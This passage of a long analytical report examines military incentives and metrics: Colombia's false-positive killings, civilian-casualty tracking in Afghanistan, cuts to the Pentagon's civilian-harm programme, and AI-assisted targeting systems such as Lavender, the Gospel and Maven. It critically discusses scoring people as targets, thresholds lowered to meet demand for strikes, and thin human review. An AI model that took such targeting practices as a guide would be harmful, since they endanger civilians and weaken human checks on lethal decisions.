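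Commanders could also be responsible without ordering anything. In an earlier decision, the JEP (2023) charged three former heads of the army's IX Brigade because they had reasonable means of controlling their subordinates and did not use them.

The tribunal issued its first sentences against soldiers in September 2025. ICTJ's *Colombian Court Ruling Sentences 12 Ex-Military Officers* (2025) reports that 12 former members of the La Popa battalion received five to eight years of reparation work for 135 deaths. An appeals chamber upheld the sentences in July 2026, according to El Espectador's *La JEP deja en firme sus dos primeras sentencias* (2026). Mejía, their former commander, denied responsibility. He received a 20-year sentence in December 2025 for 72 killings and said he would appeal.

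Directive 29 cannot have caused the La Popa killings, which began in January 2002, seven months before Uribe took office, and ended in July 2005, four months before the directive. An informal system of leave, praise and promotion was enough to produce such killings, at least in a battalion whose commander wanted a high kill count and had paramilitaries to help him.

### The reply from Uribe and his allies

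Uribe has rejected the tribunal's count as biased and argues that the blame belongs to the criminals who faked results, not to leaders who openly demanded them. Many governments demand results from their armies without soldiers murdering civilians to produce them, and the tribunal's rulings on the generals contain no evidence that Uribe ordered a false positive. But under its directive, his government paid for kills and barely checked the claims, and it was responsible for that combination whether or not it foresaw the murders.

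Some of Uribe's allies went further and defended individual officers. Mejía was one of the army's most decorated commanders, and Uribe spread the theory that he was the victim of a plot by Juan Manuel Santos, the defence minister who had removed him. Uribe's camp used the case to argue against the peace talks that Santos later opened as president. Most of these politicians had stopped mentioning Mejía years before his conviction. María Fernanda Cabal, from the right of Uribe's party, still defends him.

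Uribe's opponents have also claimed more than the figures support. As president, Gustavo Petro attributed all 7,837 victims to Uribe's Democratic Security policy, although the count runs from 12 years before the policy began to six years after Uribe left office.

### What stopped the killings

The government began to act well before the public scandal. Santos removed Mejía in January 2007, and the decree on bonuses ended in May. In November 2007 a new military directive ranked demobilisations above captures and captures above kills. Ukraine later used a similar ranking in its points system for drone units. The Colombian directive should have helped, because captured guerrillas can give information and it is much harder to pass off a living civilian as a guerrilla than a dead civilian.

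The killings continued in 2007 and 2008. JEP Visible reports that the tribunal charged 11 people over at least 120 murders committed in the Catatumbo region in those years to improve the army's statistics. In 2008 soldiers killed a group of young men from Soacha, a poor town next to Bogotá, whom recruiters had lured away with offers of work. Their mothers' search for them turned the false positives into a national scandal that autumn.

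In October 2008 the government dismissed 27 members of the army, including three generals, and Montoya resigned in November. The government amended Directive 29 that year and again in 2009, and the attorney general's office created a special unit to investigate the murders. In the CINEP data, incidents with false kills fell by 95 per cent from the 2003–08 average to 2009–10.

The timing suggests the new ranking did little by itself. It may have helped somewhat, since the tribunal's figures peak in 2007 and fall the following year. But Montoya still ran the army, Directive 29 was still in force for part of that time, and officers had better evidence of what would please their superiors than a written order. Killings fell steeply only when officers could see colleagues losing their jobs and prosecutors opening cases. Exposure, dismissals, investigations and the end of the payments all came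 within a few months of one another, so their effects can't be separated in the national figures.

General Jorge Arturo Salgado took over Borja's brigade in late 2007, around the time of the new directive. He investigated its suspiciously large number of kills, confirmed that reports were irregular and fired Borja. The brigade's reported kills fell from 181 to 60 a year. Units elsewhere kept murdering civilians under the same directive, which suggests that Salgado's investigation, rather than the directive, caused the drop. This is only one case, but it shows that a commander could detect faked kills by investigating them.

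Incidents involving real kills also fell by 87 per cent after 2008. Part of this drop may have been an unwanted effect of the reforms, if wary officers avoided combat. But guerrilla attacks continued to decline, from 0.33 to 0.22 a year per municipality, so there is no sign that security suffered.

Numerical targets returned a decade later. In May 2019 the *New York Times* reported that the army's new commander, General Nicacio Martínez, had told his officers to double the number of fighters they killed, captured or persuaded to surrender, and had them sign pledges. Because captures and surrenders also counted, units could meet the target without killing, but the order also encouraged them to attack with less certainty. Several officers feared a new wave of murders and took the documents to the newspaper within months. The army backed away from the order after the story appeared.

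## Measuring civilian harm in Afghanistan and after

In Vietnam and Colombia, armies rewarded kills and ignored civilian deaths, except when soldiers falsely reported them as enemy dead. The NATO-led coalition in Afghanistan graded districts and army units, and in 2008 it also began to keep a central record of the civilians its own troops killed and wounded. In 2009 its commander told the troops to treat those casualties as harmful to the mission.

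### The tactical directive of July 2009

In the first years of the war, American units were supposed to note civilian deaths in their routine damage reports but got little guidance on what to record. Commanders often had no figures of their own when Afghans reported deaths. President Hamid Karzai first complained in public in 2005. CNA (2018), a study of what recent operations imply for autonomous weapons, describes several attempts to respond, including approval rules that Karzai requested that year and directives to the troops in 2007 and 2008. In January 2009, NATO (2009) presented the latest version of the directive, by General David McKiernan, as a key step in avoiding civilian casualties.

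That May, American aircraft bombed the village of Garani, in Farah province, during a long firefight. US investigators counted at least 26 civilian deaths, and the Afghan government counted 140. US Central Command, the headquarters responsible for the region, found the strikes lawful. *New Directive on Air Strikes* (2009), in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that the command also advised troops to treat avoiding civilian casualties as "a fundamental aspect of mission success" when there was no direct or imminent threat. By that standard, a lawful strike that hit its target could still fail because it killed civilians.

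McChrystal took command in June and issued a new directive on 2 July. He wrote that the coalition would not win by the number of Taliban it killed, and that it had to separate the insurgents from the population. *Directive re-emphasizes protecting Afghan civilians* (Garamone, 2009) describes the directive as much clearer on air support, house searches and respect for Afghan culture than earlier guidance.

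The directive required commanders to weigh the gain from air strikes near homes against civilian casualties, and allowed them to bomb residential compounds only under limited conditions, which remained secret. A coalition official had said beforehand that troops would have to break away from militants hiding among villagers, according to the Pulitzer Center's *U.S. to limit air power in Afghanistan* (2009). In a passage quoted by Defense Update, the directive barred coalition troops from entering or firing on mosques and other religious or historical sites except in self-defence. Afghan forces would carry out any searches of these sites.

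McKiernan set up the Civilian Casualty Tracking Cell in 2008 to give commanders timely figures. McChrystal standardised how units reported to it, and in 2011 General John Allen created a larger team to look for patterns in the incidents. Every Casualty's *How civilian casualties were “tracked” in Afghanistan* says that the data influenced later directives and pre-deployment training. Commanders also used the figures to dispute allegations they thought were false.

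The coalition also changed how it planned operations. CNA gives the example of placing snipers in key positions beforehand, so that troops who came under fire were less likely to need artillery or bombs. Intelligence staff spent more time learning what normal life looked like in an area, which made it easier to tell a farmer's routine from preparations for an attack.

### Fewer deaths from air strikes

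The UN mission in Afghanistan, UNAMA, kept its own count of civilian deaths. Its figures for "pro-government forces" combine international and Afghan troops, so they do not give a separate count of deaths caused by the coalition.

| Year | Civilians killed by pro-government forces | Civilians killed by insurgents |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 828 | 1,160 |
| 2009 | 596 | 1,630 |
| 2010 | 440 | 2,080 |

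Civilian deaths caused by pro-government forces fell by 47 per cent in two years, although the number of foreign troops more than doubled. UNAMA attributed the fall in 2009 to measures the international forces had taken. The directive covered only the second half of that year, so earlier measures may have caused part of the fall.

Air strikes caused 359 of the 596 civilian deaths in 2009 but only 171 deaths in 2010, even though, as UNAMA noted, pro-government forces used aircraft significantly more in 2010. Deaths from all other causes, such as ground fighting and shootings at checkpoints, rose from 237 to 269. The whole fall in deaths therefore came from air strikes, which the directive had restricted most. This makes it more likely that the rules caused the fall, since a general lull in the war would probably have reduced the other deaths as well.

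UNAMA recorded more civilian deaths in 2010 than in any of the previous three years, because insurgents killed many more people. The coalition had reduced the civilian harm caused by its own forces, which it controlled most directly, but McChrystal's strategy also required it to protect Afghans from the Taliban.

### Did civilian deaths lead to more attacks?

McChrystal's argument assumed that killing civilians created enemies. Luke Condra, Joseph Felter, Radha Iyengar and Jacob Shapiro tested this in *The Effect of Civilian Casualties in Afghanistan and Iraq* (2010), using the coalition's records of civilian casualties. Dangerous districts have more civilian deaths and more attacks whether or not one causes the other, so the researchers compared districts where violence had previously followed similar trends. They estimated that a typical incident in which the coalition harmed civilians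 led to about six additional insurgent attacks in an average-sized district over the next six weeks.

They interpreted this as revenge because the effect was local and lasted for weeks. Matching on past trends cannot rule out that something else changed at the same time, such as the start of an offensive that caused both the casualties and the attacks. They found no similar lasting effect in Iraq.

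In *The Effect of Civilian Casualties on Wartime Informing*, Shaver and Shapiro (2016) used declassified records of tips to the coalition in Iraq. They found that tips fell after coalition forces accidentally killed civilians and rose after insurgents killed civilians. A force that depends on residents to report roadside bombs therefore has a reason to care about civilian deaths even if no one takes up arms in revenge.

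### The complaint from the troops

Many soldiers thought the restrictions behind these gains put them in more danger. RFE/RL reported that they were frustrated that they could not call in air strikes on buildings where suspected Taliban were hiding, or fire on militants who had not fired first. The directive let troops defend themselves when they had no other option, but a soldier under fire may not be able to tell whether he has another option.

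Some officers also applied the rules more strictly than McChrystal had written them. In August 2010 his successor, General David Petraeus, issued an updated directive. The Irish Times' *Petraeus clarifies rules on air strikes* explains that the update could address concerns that some troops had avoided calling in aircraft when it was appropriate. Unless troops were at risk, Petraeus still required commanders to affirm that their fire would not harm civilians. But in the unclassified text published by DVIDS, he barred subordinates from tightening the guidance without his approval. An officer who expects an investigation after a civilian death, but none after letting a gunman escape, has good reason to add a safety margin. If each level of command adds its own, the platoon ends up with a much stricter rule than the general intended.

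The available evidence suggests that the restrictions did not make the war more dangerous for the coalition overall. CNA reports no apparent rise in friendly casualties or drop in mission effectiveness, which it says improved in some settings. Deaths among foreign troops rose from about 300 in 2008 to about 700 in 2010, but the number of troops grew roughly in proportion, and they were moving into Taliban strongholds. These figures do not show what would have happened under the old rules. They could also hide units that suffered because help came late, so the soldiers' complaint may have been right about particular battles.

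### Who gets into the count

A force can count only the civilians it recognises as civilians. CNA found that misidentification caused about half of the civilian casualties US forces inflicted in Afghanistan. In May 2011, soldiers at an observation post in Kunar province saw four people digging and moving rocks on a ridge from which insurgents had attacked before. One seemed to have a weapon on their back. The soldiers attacked, and an hour later the district police told them they had killed one girl and wounded four. The girls, aged 6 to 17, had been cutting grass with sickles. In another case, a sniper shot a man carrying what looked like a weapon, and Afghan police working with the sniper team realised he was a local farmer.

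Both times, Afghans who knew the area corrected the mistake. Without them, the unit would probably have reported the dead as insurgents. Civilian counts depend heavily on how unidentified bodies are classified. In 2012 the *New York Times* reported that when the US government counted deaths from drone strikes, it treated all men of military age in a strike zone as combatants unless intelligence later proved them innocent. That rule lowers the civilian count when little is known about the dead.

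In the war against Islamic State, which began in 2014, the US-led coalition relied heavily on air power and had few troops on the ground to inspect the results. It checked allegations mainly against its own strike logs and video. For *The Uncounted* (2017), the journalists Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal visited the sites of 103 air strikes in three areas of northern Iraq. They found that one in five had killed civilians, whereas the coalition acknowledged civilian deaths in about one in 157 of its strikes in Iraq. The three areas may not have been typical, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of more than thirty times. The coalition eventually accepted responsibility for about 1,400 civilian deaths in the whole campaign in Iraq and Syria. Airwars, a British group that compiles local reports, put the figure at more than 8,000.

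Independent counts have weaknesses of their own. Airwars works mostly from a distance and cannot see classified strike records, so it may sometimes include fighters or people killed by another air force. But an official count also depends on how many allegations arrive and what happens to them:

official count = civilian deaths × share reported × share examined × share accepted

Suppose a campaign kills 100 civilians and half the deaths lead to an allegation. If staff examine 80 per cent of the allegations and accept half of those, the official count is 20. If the force then dismisses most of the staff and examines only 8 per cent, the count falls to 2, although just as many people have died.

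### The 2022 action plan

In August 2022, after press investigations of botched strikes in Afghanistan and Syria, the Pentagon adopted the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan. It set 11 objectives and 133 actions, due by the end of September 2025. Just Security's *Congress Can Act Now on U.S. DoD Inspector’s Report*, by a member of a civilian-protection group, describes the main requirements. Military commands would add staff to map where people lived and which services they depended on, and other staff to assess reports of harm. The plan also called for "red teams" to challenge the assumptions behind a proposed strike. A new Civilian Protection Center of Excellence would provide training and research, and a shared database would record incidents.

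The DoD Inspector General (2026), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, judged that by February 2025 the department had mostly completed seven of the objectives and partly completed the other four. It also criticised how the department tracked progress. Offices reported their own progress in a software tool, and a Pentagon official said the data were incomplete and inaccurate. The Joint Staff replied that it had checked the commands' reports. Even accurate data would not have shown whether a command was killing fewer civilians, because the 133 actions were mostly measures of performance.

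Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who took office in January 2025, regarded the military's civilian-protection programme as an obstacle to "maximum lethality". ProPublica's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026) reports that he asked senior commanders to choose among cutting 65 per cent of the staff, keeping only a small office in Washington, or closing the programme. Nine chose the first option, which preserved the most, and two asked to keep everything. Central Command warned that cuts would raise the risk of hitting the wrong targets. The Army's civilian leadership disagreed and called the programme redundant.

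Ismay and Khan reported in *Hegseth cuts Pentagon work on preventing civilian harm* that by March 2025 staff at the Pentagon's policy office and at the center had heard that both would close. In June the Army folded the center into its other policy offices, according to *Army Eliminates Office for Minimizing Civilian Deaths on Battlefields* (2025). Congress had required the center by law, so the Pentagon could not abolish it outright, but its staff fell from 40 to 9 during the year. According to ProPublica, the number of people doing this work across the department fell from just under 200 to about two dozen, some of them part-time. The Army also stopped paying for the database, which had been on course to open in October 2025.

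The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026) reports that the remaining staff developed an AI assistant to analyse data on civilians near a military operation. In an Army exercise, it cut the time to produce an assessment by 97 per cent. That figure does not measure whether the assessments were right.

The cuts coincided with new campaigns. In the spring of 2025, American strikes in Yemen killed 153 civilians by the Pentagon's count and at least 224 by Airwars'. The Pentagon's total for the whole year was also 153, which excluded everyone killed in air strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific, according to CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026). On the first day of the war with Iran, in February 2026, an American strike hit a school in the city of Minab and killed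 more than 100 children. Early accounts of the military's investigation attribute the strike to outdated intelligence. The programme's staff were supposed to help catch such errors, but there is no public evidence that they would have caught this one.

The effect on investigations is clearer. Central Command had one person left working on civilian harm when the war began. In May its commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, said he knew of one active civilian casualty investigation after the use of 13,629 munitions. Airwars had recorded hundreds of incidents by then. When a senator asked him about public reports of nearly 40 strikes on schools and hospitals, he said his command had not looked into them. Five days later he testified that he and his team had spent the weekend reviewing the reports, and that only the reported strike in Minab matched an American one.

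The inspector general concluded that the department might be breaking the law that requires it to have and follow a civilian casualty policy. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's head of policy, did not accept that the department needed a plan to comply. But in April 2026 he proposed rebuilding the programme with 70 full-time staff, and ProPublica reported in August that the commanders supported him. In September the group of countries working on civilian protection, which the United States co-founded, met at NATO headquarters without an American delegation (Allam and Rose, *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians*, 2026).

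### Penalty, constraint or outside count

A designer who wants a weapon to avoid civilian harm could subtract a penalty for harm from the weapon's objective, forbid harm outright, or have someone else measure it. Together, the 2009 directive and the UN's count included versions of all three.

The directive's instruction to weigh an air strike's benefits against its harms works like a penalty, and someone has to decide how large the penalty should be. Condra and colleagues' estimate could be used to set it, since a commander who cared only about the number of attacks would avoid a strike expected to cause a typical harmful incident unless it prevented at least six attacks. But the same reasoning would give civilians in Iraq much less protection, because the researchers found no lasting rise in attacks there. A penalty based on strategic harm protects people only where harming them is bad for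 the mission. The American programme was vulnerable for a similar reason, because Central Command defended it as "making us more lethal", and a defense secretary who did not believe that had little reason to keep it.

The rule on mosques was closer to a hard constraint. It was practical because soldiers can usually recognise a mosque. The law of war already forbids deliberate attacks on civilians, and the soldiers in Kunar thought they were obeying it. A constraint on striking visible things, such as houses and mosques, will sometimes forbid a strike that would harm no civilians, and insurgents can exploit it by hiding in these buildings. The exception for self-defence is also open to abuse, as was the exception for units in contact with the enemy during Operation Speedy Express.

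An outside count is too slow to guide a single strike, but it can show whether the penalties and constraints are working. The tracking cell and the Pentagon's assessment teams were useful because they could see military records, but they belonged to the organisation they were measuring, which could ignore them or remove their staff. UNAMA and Airwars did not depend on the Pentagon in this way. The three methods therefore work best together, with constraints covering what a weapon can reliably recognise, penalties covering the harm that remains uncertain, and outsiders checking the results.

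CNA recommends that countries judge autonomous weapons partly by how often they hit the wrong people compared with other weapons. The comparison would be fair only if someone other than the operator identified the dead, because a weapon that misclassifies a farmer as a fighter will also record him as one.

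## Targets per day in AI-assisted targeting

Israel and the United States now use software that searches large amounts of intelligence and suggests targets to human analysts. People still approve the strikes, as they did when sensors directed bombers to the Ho Chi Minh Trail, so these systems are not autonomous weapons. But someone has to decide whether the software is good enough to use, and the published figures mostly measure speed, volume and the share of correct answers in a sample.

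### What the Gospel and Lavender do

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) confirms that it uses two tools, the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) and Lavender. In a statement last updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) says that the Gospel combines data from many sources and suggests physical objects that may be linked to an armed group, so that an analyst can investigate them. The IDF first used the Gospel in an operation in 2021. The IDF describes Lavender as a database that connects information about members of armed groups in Gaza.

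The Washington Post interviewed more than a dozen people familiar with the systems and reported that the Gospel draws on hundreds of algorithms that search intercepted messages, satellite images and social media for signs of tunnels, rockets and other targets. A former officer said image recognition could find traces of a buried rocket launcher in 30 minutes, a job that used to take a week.

The best-known figure for speed comes from Aviv Kochavi, a former Israeli chief of staff. In Ynetnews' *IDF possesses Matrix-like capabilities, ex-Israeli army chief says*, he says the army used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza, but that during the fighting of May 2021 a new directorate of several hundred people using AI produced 100 a day, half of which the army attacked. Taken literally, that is 730 times the old rate. But JNS's *IDF identifies ‘as many targets in a month as it did* (2022) reports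 Kochavi saying the army now found as many targets in a month as it once did in a year, only 12 times the old rate. He may have been comparing different periods or fronts. Neither figure separates the effect of the software from that of the extra staff and the urgency of war.

On 7 October 2023, Hamas and other armed groups attacked southern Israel, killing about 1,200 people and taking about 240 hostages. Israel responded by bombing Gaza and publicised the pace of its strikes. In early November a senior intelligence official said Israel had struck more than 11,000 targets, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IDF uses AI to strike over 11,000 terror target in Gaza* (2023). OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) reported that the number had passed 22,000 by mid-December.

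### What unnamed officers described

Most of what is publicly known about Lavender comes from six unnamed intelligence officers whom the journalist Yuval Abraham interviewed for *‘Lavender’* (2024). They said it gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. Lavender learned from data on known members to find people who resembled them. According to The Washington Post's sources, a person's score could rise if they shared a WhatsApp group with a militant or often changed their phone number or address. Anyone who scored above a threshold became a potential target. At its peak, the list of potential targets had 37,000 names, mostly of supposed junior members.

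The officers said that, about two weeks into the war, the army allowed them to rely on the list. Staff had checked a random sample of several hundred names and found that 90 per cent had links to Hamas. After that, officers did not have to look at the intelligence behind a name. One said that he spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to check that the target was a man, because the armed wings have no women.

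The Washington Post's sources described reviews that took from three minutes to five hours. They also said that the army had required two pieces of intelligence from human sources to confirm a Lavender suggestion, cut this to one at the start of the war, and sometimes attacked with none. Review times may have differed because the witnesses served in different units or at different stages of the war.

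Two officers Abraham interviewed said that they could kill up to 15 or 20 civilians in a strike on a junior member. The army accepted more than 100 civilian deaths in a strike on a few senior commanders. One officer recalled that the limit for junior members fell to five after the first week, which made it hard to attack a man at home with his family, and that the army then raised it again. *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024), a New York Times investigation based on more than 100 interviews with soldiers and officials, reports that an order of 7 October let officers endanger up to 20 people in each strike. A former legal adviser to the army said that the accepted number in 2014 had been one civilian for a senior militant. +972 Magazine notes that an American general who helped run the air war against Islamic State told an interviewer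 that his limit for a low-level commander was typically zero.

The officers' accounts are not fully consistent. One said that the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two, but others dated the general approval of Lavender's list to about the end of that period. None gave a more precise figure than "thousands" for the people on the list whom the army attacked. But the larger newspaper investigations, which relied on many more witnesses, support the main points about scoring, weaker checks and higher limits.

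### The army's answer

In its April 2024 reply to the Guardian, the IDF called Lavender "not a system, but simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It denied that the database was a list of confirmed operatives it could attack, and that it used any AI system that identifies terrorists or tries to predict whether someone is one.

According to its longer statement, a trained analyst must identify each target after independently examining the software's suggestion and the sources behind it. An authorised intelligence officer must approve the target before an operational commander decides whether to strike. Neither tool may be the sole basis for a target, and neither produces intelligence that an analyst could not otherwise obtain. The commander must weigh the expected civilian harm against the military advantage for each strike, not for a whole category of targets.

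The army also says it does not strike when the expected harm is excessive. It says most of its bombs are precision-guided, other developed armies also use unguided bombs, and its aircraft calculate the release point to make unguided bombs accurate. It blames Hamas for placing fighters and equipment among civilians, which Abraham's officers partly confirmed. It "outright rejects" the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes. It told The Washington Post that the tools had, if anything, reduced civilian harm and made the process more accurate. According to Country News, the army acknowledged that its rules of engagement changed after 7 October but said its methods had stayed within the law.

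Much of the disagreement arises because one side describes the rules and the other describes what people did. Both accounts could be accurate if staff under pressure skipped required steps. But the two sides contradict each other on whether there were fixed limits for civilian deaths and whether the army used software to predict who was a militant. Abraham obtained footage of a 2023 lecture by the head of the AI centre in Unit 8200, the army's signals intelligence unit. The officer described software that ranked people by how closely they resembled known militants, and said that his staff chose the threshold. He stressed that people made the final decisions, and he may not have been describing Lavender. But the army had evidently built a system of this kind by 2021, which is hard to reconcile with its denial unless it had stopped using the system or meant something narrower by "predict".

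### Ninety per cent of what?

If the sample was representative, the 90 per cent figure is the share of listed people who belonged on the list, which statisticians call precision. On a list of 37,000, that leaves 3,700 people who should not be there. With a sample of 300 names, the margin of error is about 3.4 percentage points either way, so the number of wrong names could be from about 2,400 to 5,000.

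There is reason to suspect that the true number was higher. If 90 per cent of the people on the list were real members, it would include 33,300 of them. Before the war, American and Israeli estimates put Hamas's armed wing at 25,000 to 30,000 people, according to The Guardian's *‘The machine did it coldly’* (2024). Islamic Jihad's fighters could account for the difference, or the estimates could have been too low. But the list may also have included many people whom the earlier estimates would not have counted as fighters.

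The threshold for adding a name also affects the list's accuracy. One officer said that the size of the list depended on "where you set the bar", and that a lower bar brought in police and civil defence workers. Suppose that a list of 20,000 names is 90 per cent correct, and that lowering the threshold adds 17,000 names that are 70 per cent correct. The longer list has 2,000 + 5,100 = 7,100 wrong names, and its precision is 81 per cent. Applying the original 90 per cent figure to the longer list would give an estimate of 3,700 wrong names.

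The result also depends on who decides what counts as a correct answer. The army's stated legal standard is membership of an organised armed group or direct participation in hostilities. According to the officers, the sample tested for affiliation with Hamas, which also ran Gaza's government. A source who worked with Lavender's developers said that they used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers in the training data. For example, checkers using the same loose definition might accept 270 of 300 names, including 45 police or civil defence workers who do not meet the legal standard. They would report 90 per cent precision, but precision by the legal standard would be 225 / 300, or 75 per cent. On the full list, the number of wrong names would rise from 3,700 to 9,250 without any change in the software.

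NE Herald's *Lavender and Gospel* quotes an army statement that describes the Gospel's goal as a complete match between the machine's recommendation and a person's identification. This goal has a similar problem, because a system could meet it by reproducing every mistake that the analysts make.

The sample also checked only one step in the process. Even when the list named the right man, the army could kill someone else. One officer said that most of Lavender's mistakes came from phones, because a target might give his phone to a son or brother, whom the army then bombed at home.

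Other software estimated how many people were near a target. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four of the army's digital tools relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. A soldier told The Washington Post that one method divided the number of phones connecting to a nearby mast by the district's normal population. If the result was 25 per cent or less, the software showed a green light and a commander could consider bombing. Suppose that 1,000 people live in a district, half of them are children without phones, and half of the adults' phones have run out of power. The software counts 250 phones and shows green, even if nobody has left.

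Even perfect identification would have done little to protect the people living with the targets. One officer gave the example of a Hamas member at home with ten civilians. In 100 such strikes with a list that is 90 per cent correct, the army would kill 90 members, 10 wrongly listed men and 1,000 other people. A perfect list would save only the 10 wrongly listed men. In this example, nearly all the civilian deaths occur because the army chose to attack men at home and accept ten deaths for each of them. David Omand, a former head of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, similarly said in The National (2024) that if things were going wrong, it was because people had the wrong rules, not because the machines were malfunctioning. But the software still contributed, because without such a long list the army could not have applied those rules to so many junior members.

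### Maven and a thousand targets in a day

The main American system is the Maven Smart System, which grew out of a Pentagon project founded in 2017. Palantir is its main software contractor. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, the system puts drone video, satellite images, radar and other intelligence on one map, and image-recognition models draw boxes around possible targets. A user can select a target, compare the aircraft or weapons that could reach it, order a strike and watch the result without leaving the program. Large language models help users search the data and suggest courses of action.

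*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) examines how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed the system in a series of exercises. The corps's targeting cell of about 20 people matched the performance of an Iraq War cell of more than 2,000. Army leaders hoped that units could eventually make 1,000 good decisions an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss. If a cell of 20 people did this alone, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's time (20 × 3,600 / 1,000).

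General Michael Kurilla, who championed the project, judged its progress by targeting efficiency rather than software milestones. This sensibly avoided rewarding developers for features nobody needed, but an efficient targeting cell can still choose the wrong targets. The corps fired at practice targets, so its exercises could not show how often it would have hit civilians in a war.

The United States then used Maven in its war with Iran. CSIS reports that the system helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what was possible before. That averages one target every 86 seconds, but planners may have had longer to examine each one, because they can prepare targets long before a war. Hvylya, citing The Economist, reports that the Israelis brought a bank of thousands of Iranian targets to the joint planning, each already matched with a weapon. The number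 of strikes in a day also depends on how many aircraft and missiles are available.

CSIS argues that Maven can speed up decisions without making the analysis less rigorous, but it gives no error rate. In tests before the Iran war, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for the corps's human analysts. The software also did worse outside deserts, which dominated its training data. Soldiers in Probasco's study noticed that a change in weather had made an algorithm less accurate, and they worked with its developers to improve it. The models have probably improved since those tests, but tests in laboratories and exercises can't show how well they perform against an enemy who hides.

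Early accounts blame outdated intelligence for the strike on the Minab school on the first day of the war, though that does not establish that Maven played a part. A system that combines existing data can pass on old errors as quickly as new facts, and a count of targets struck does not distinguish a school from a missile launcher.

### Performance and effect

| Published figure | What it measures |
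|---|---|
| 100 new targets a day in Gaza | Output of the targeting staff |
| 22,000 targets struck by mid-December 2023 | Number of attacks |
| 90 per cent accuracy in a sample | Quality of the list, by the checkers' definition |
| 20 people doing the work of 2,000 | Labour saved |
| 1,000 targets struck in 24 hours | Pace of attack |

All of these measure performance. Even a better accuracy test would show only how well the staff did the task. Airwars published a count of 136 Israeli strikes that each killed at least 15 people. This count does measure an effect, but it covers only harm and does not show which strikes involved AI. To judge whether the bombing was working, an analyst might track rocket fire from Gaza or the number of fighters that Hamas could still organise.

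Blaise Misztal of the Jewish Institute for National Security of America, who supports the technology, told The Washington Post that finding targets faster would shorten a war and reduce casualties. When the article appeared, the war had lasted 14 months, and Gaza's health ministry, whose data the army disputes, had counted 45,000 dead without separating fighters from civilians. This gives his claim little support, though it does not refute it, since the war might have lasted even longer without the software. One officer Abraham interviewed thought the killing had made Israel safer in the short term but would help Hamas recruit for years. Condra and colleagues similarly found that civilian deaths led to more attacks in Afghanistan.

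### Did volume become the goal?

The best argument for these systems is that they give people more time to think. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who was Project Maven's founding director, said that staff used to spend 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. Suppose a target used to take 100 minutes, 97 of them for gathering data, and software cuts the gathering to 7 minutes. A headquarters can then spend 93 minutes analysing each target, or it can keep the analysis at 3 minutes and produce ten times as many targets. In the second case, even if the error rate stays the same, there are ten times as many mistakes.

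The Israeli testimony suggests that the army mostly prioritized volume in the first weeks of the war. In an earlier +972 Magazine article, a member of the targeting staff said that the work was like a factory, that they had no time to look closely at a target, and that superiors judged them by how many targets they produced. Abraham's senior officer remembered people shouting "Bring us more targets". Another officer, on his own initiative, added about 1,200 people to a system that tracked when targets came home, because the number of attacks had fallen.

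A shortage of time does not fully explain the short reviews. The Washington Post reports that about 300 soldiers worked in the target centre. Working 12 hours a day, 300 people could spend an hour on each of the 37,000 names in just over ten days. It would have taken longer because the soldiers had other work and were not all analysts, but the army could have waited or attacked fewer junior members.

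The most damaging evidence is the senior officer's statement that on days without enough targets, the army lowered the threshold and attacked people with lower scores. If the software only sped up lawful decisions, the number of valid targets would not depend on how many strikes the army wanted that day. An army could reasonably examine the most likely suspects first, but it would then need to check the less certain ones more carefully, and the officers described the same brief check for all junior targets. The army also seems to have relaxed its limit on civilian deaths to meet the demand for strikes, at least in the case of the limit of five. The officer choosing a target had to obey that limit, but commanders could change it.

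Some of the testimony suggests that the army did not treat volume as an end in itself. The officers said that the army avoided spending expensive bombs on junior members and spared some who lived in tall buildings. One said that it stopped bombing junior members mainly to save munitions for a possible war in Lebanon, whereas an army that cared only about the count would have continued. One officer also put more trust in the statistical system than in a soldier who had just lost a friend. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes that the army used AI more for speed than for accuracy, which fits the evidence better than the pursuit of volume for its own sake.

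The case against Maven is weaker. An American general told The Economist that Israel had given such systems more autonomy to generate targets than he would ever have been allowed. Maven's goal of 1,000 decisions an hour also includes decisions to dismiss a target, so a cell could meet it while rejecting most of what the software suggests. But if commanders praise a cell for the number of targets it strikes, as much of the publicity about Iran does, its staff will have less reason to reject targets.

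Both armies could test their claims with records they probably already keep, such as the time spent on each review, the threshold in force each day and the share of suggestions that analysts rejected. An analyst who rejects 1 per cent of a list that is 10 per cent wrong catches at most a tenth of the errors.

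## Ukraine's points for verified drone strikes

Ukraine's government expresses its military priorities in points, whereas Israeli targeting staff inferred that volume mattered because their superiors shouted for more targets. Under Ukraine's Army of Drones Bonus programme, also known as ePoints, a unit earns a set number of points for each kind of target it hits and spends them on new equipment. Few armed forces have come so close to writing a reward function for their soldiers. In the second half of 2025, killing a Russian infantryman earned 12 points, and a basic attack drone cost about 1.3.

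### From a strike to a new drone

Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's digital minister, first proposed the scheme in the summer of 2023. He told Shuster (2025), for *How Ukraine Gamified Drone Warfare*, that the generals thought it was insane. Nearly a year later President Volodymyr Zelensky ordered them to adopt it, and it began in August 2024.

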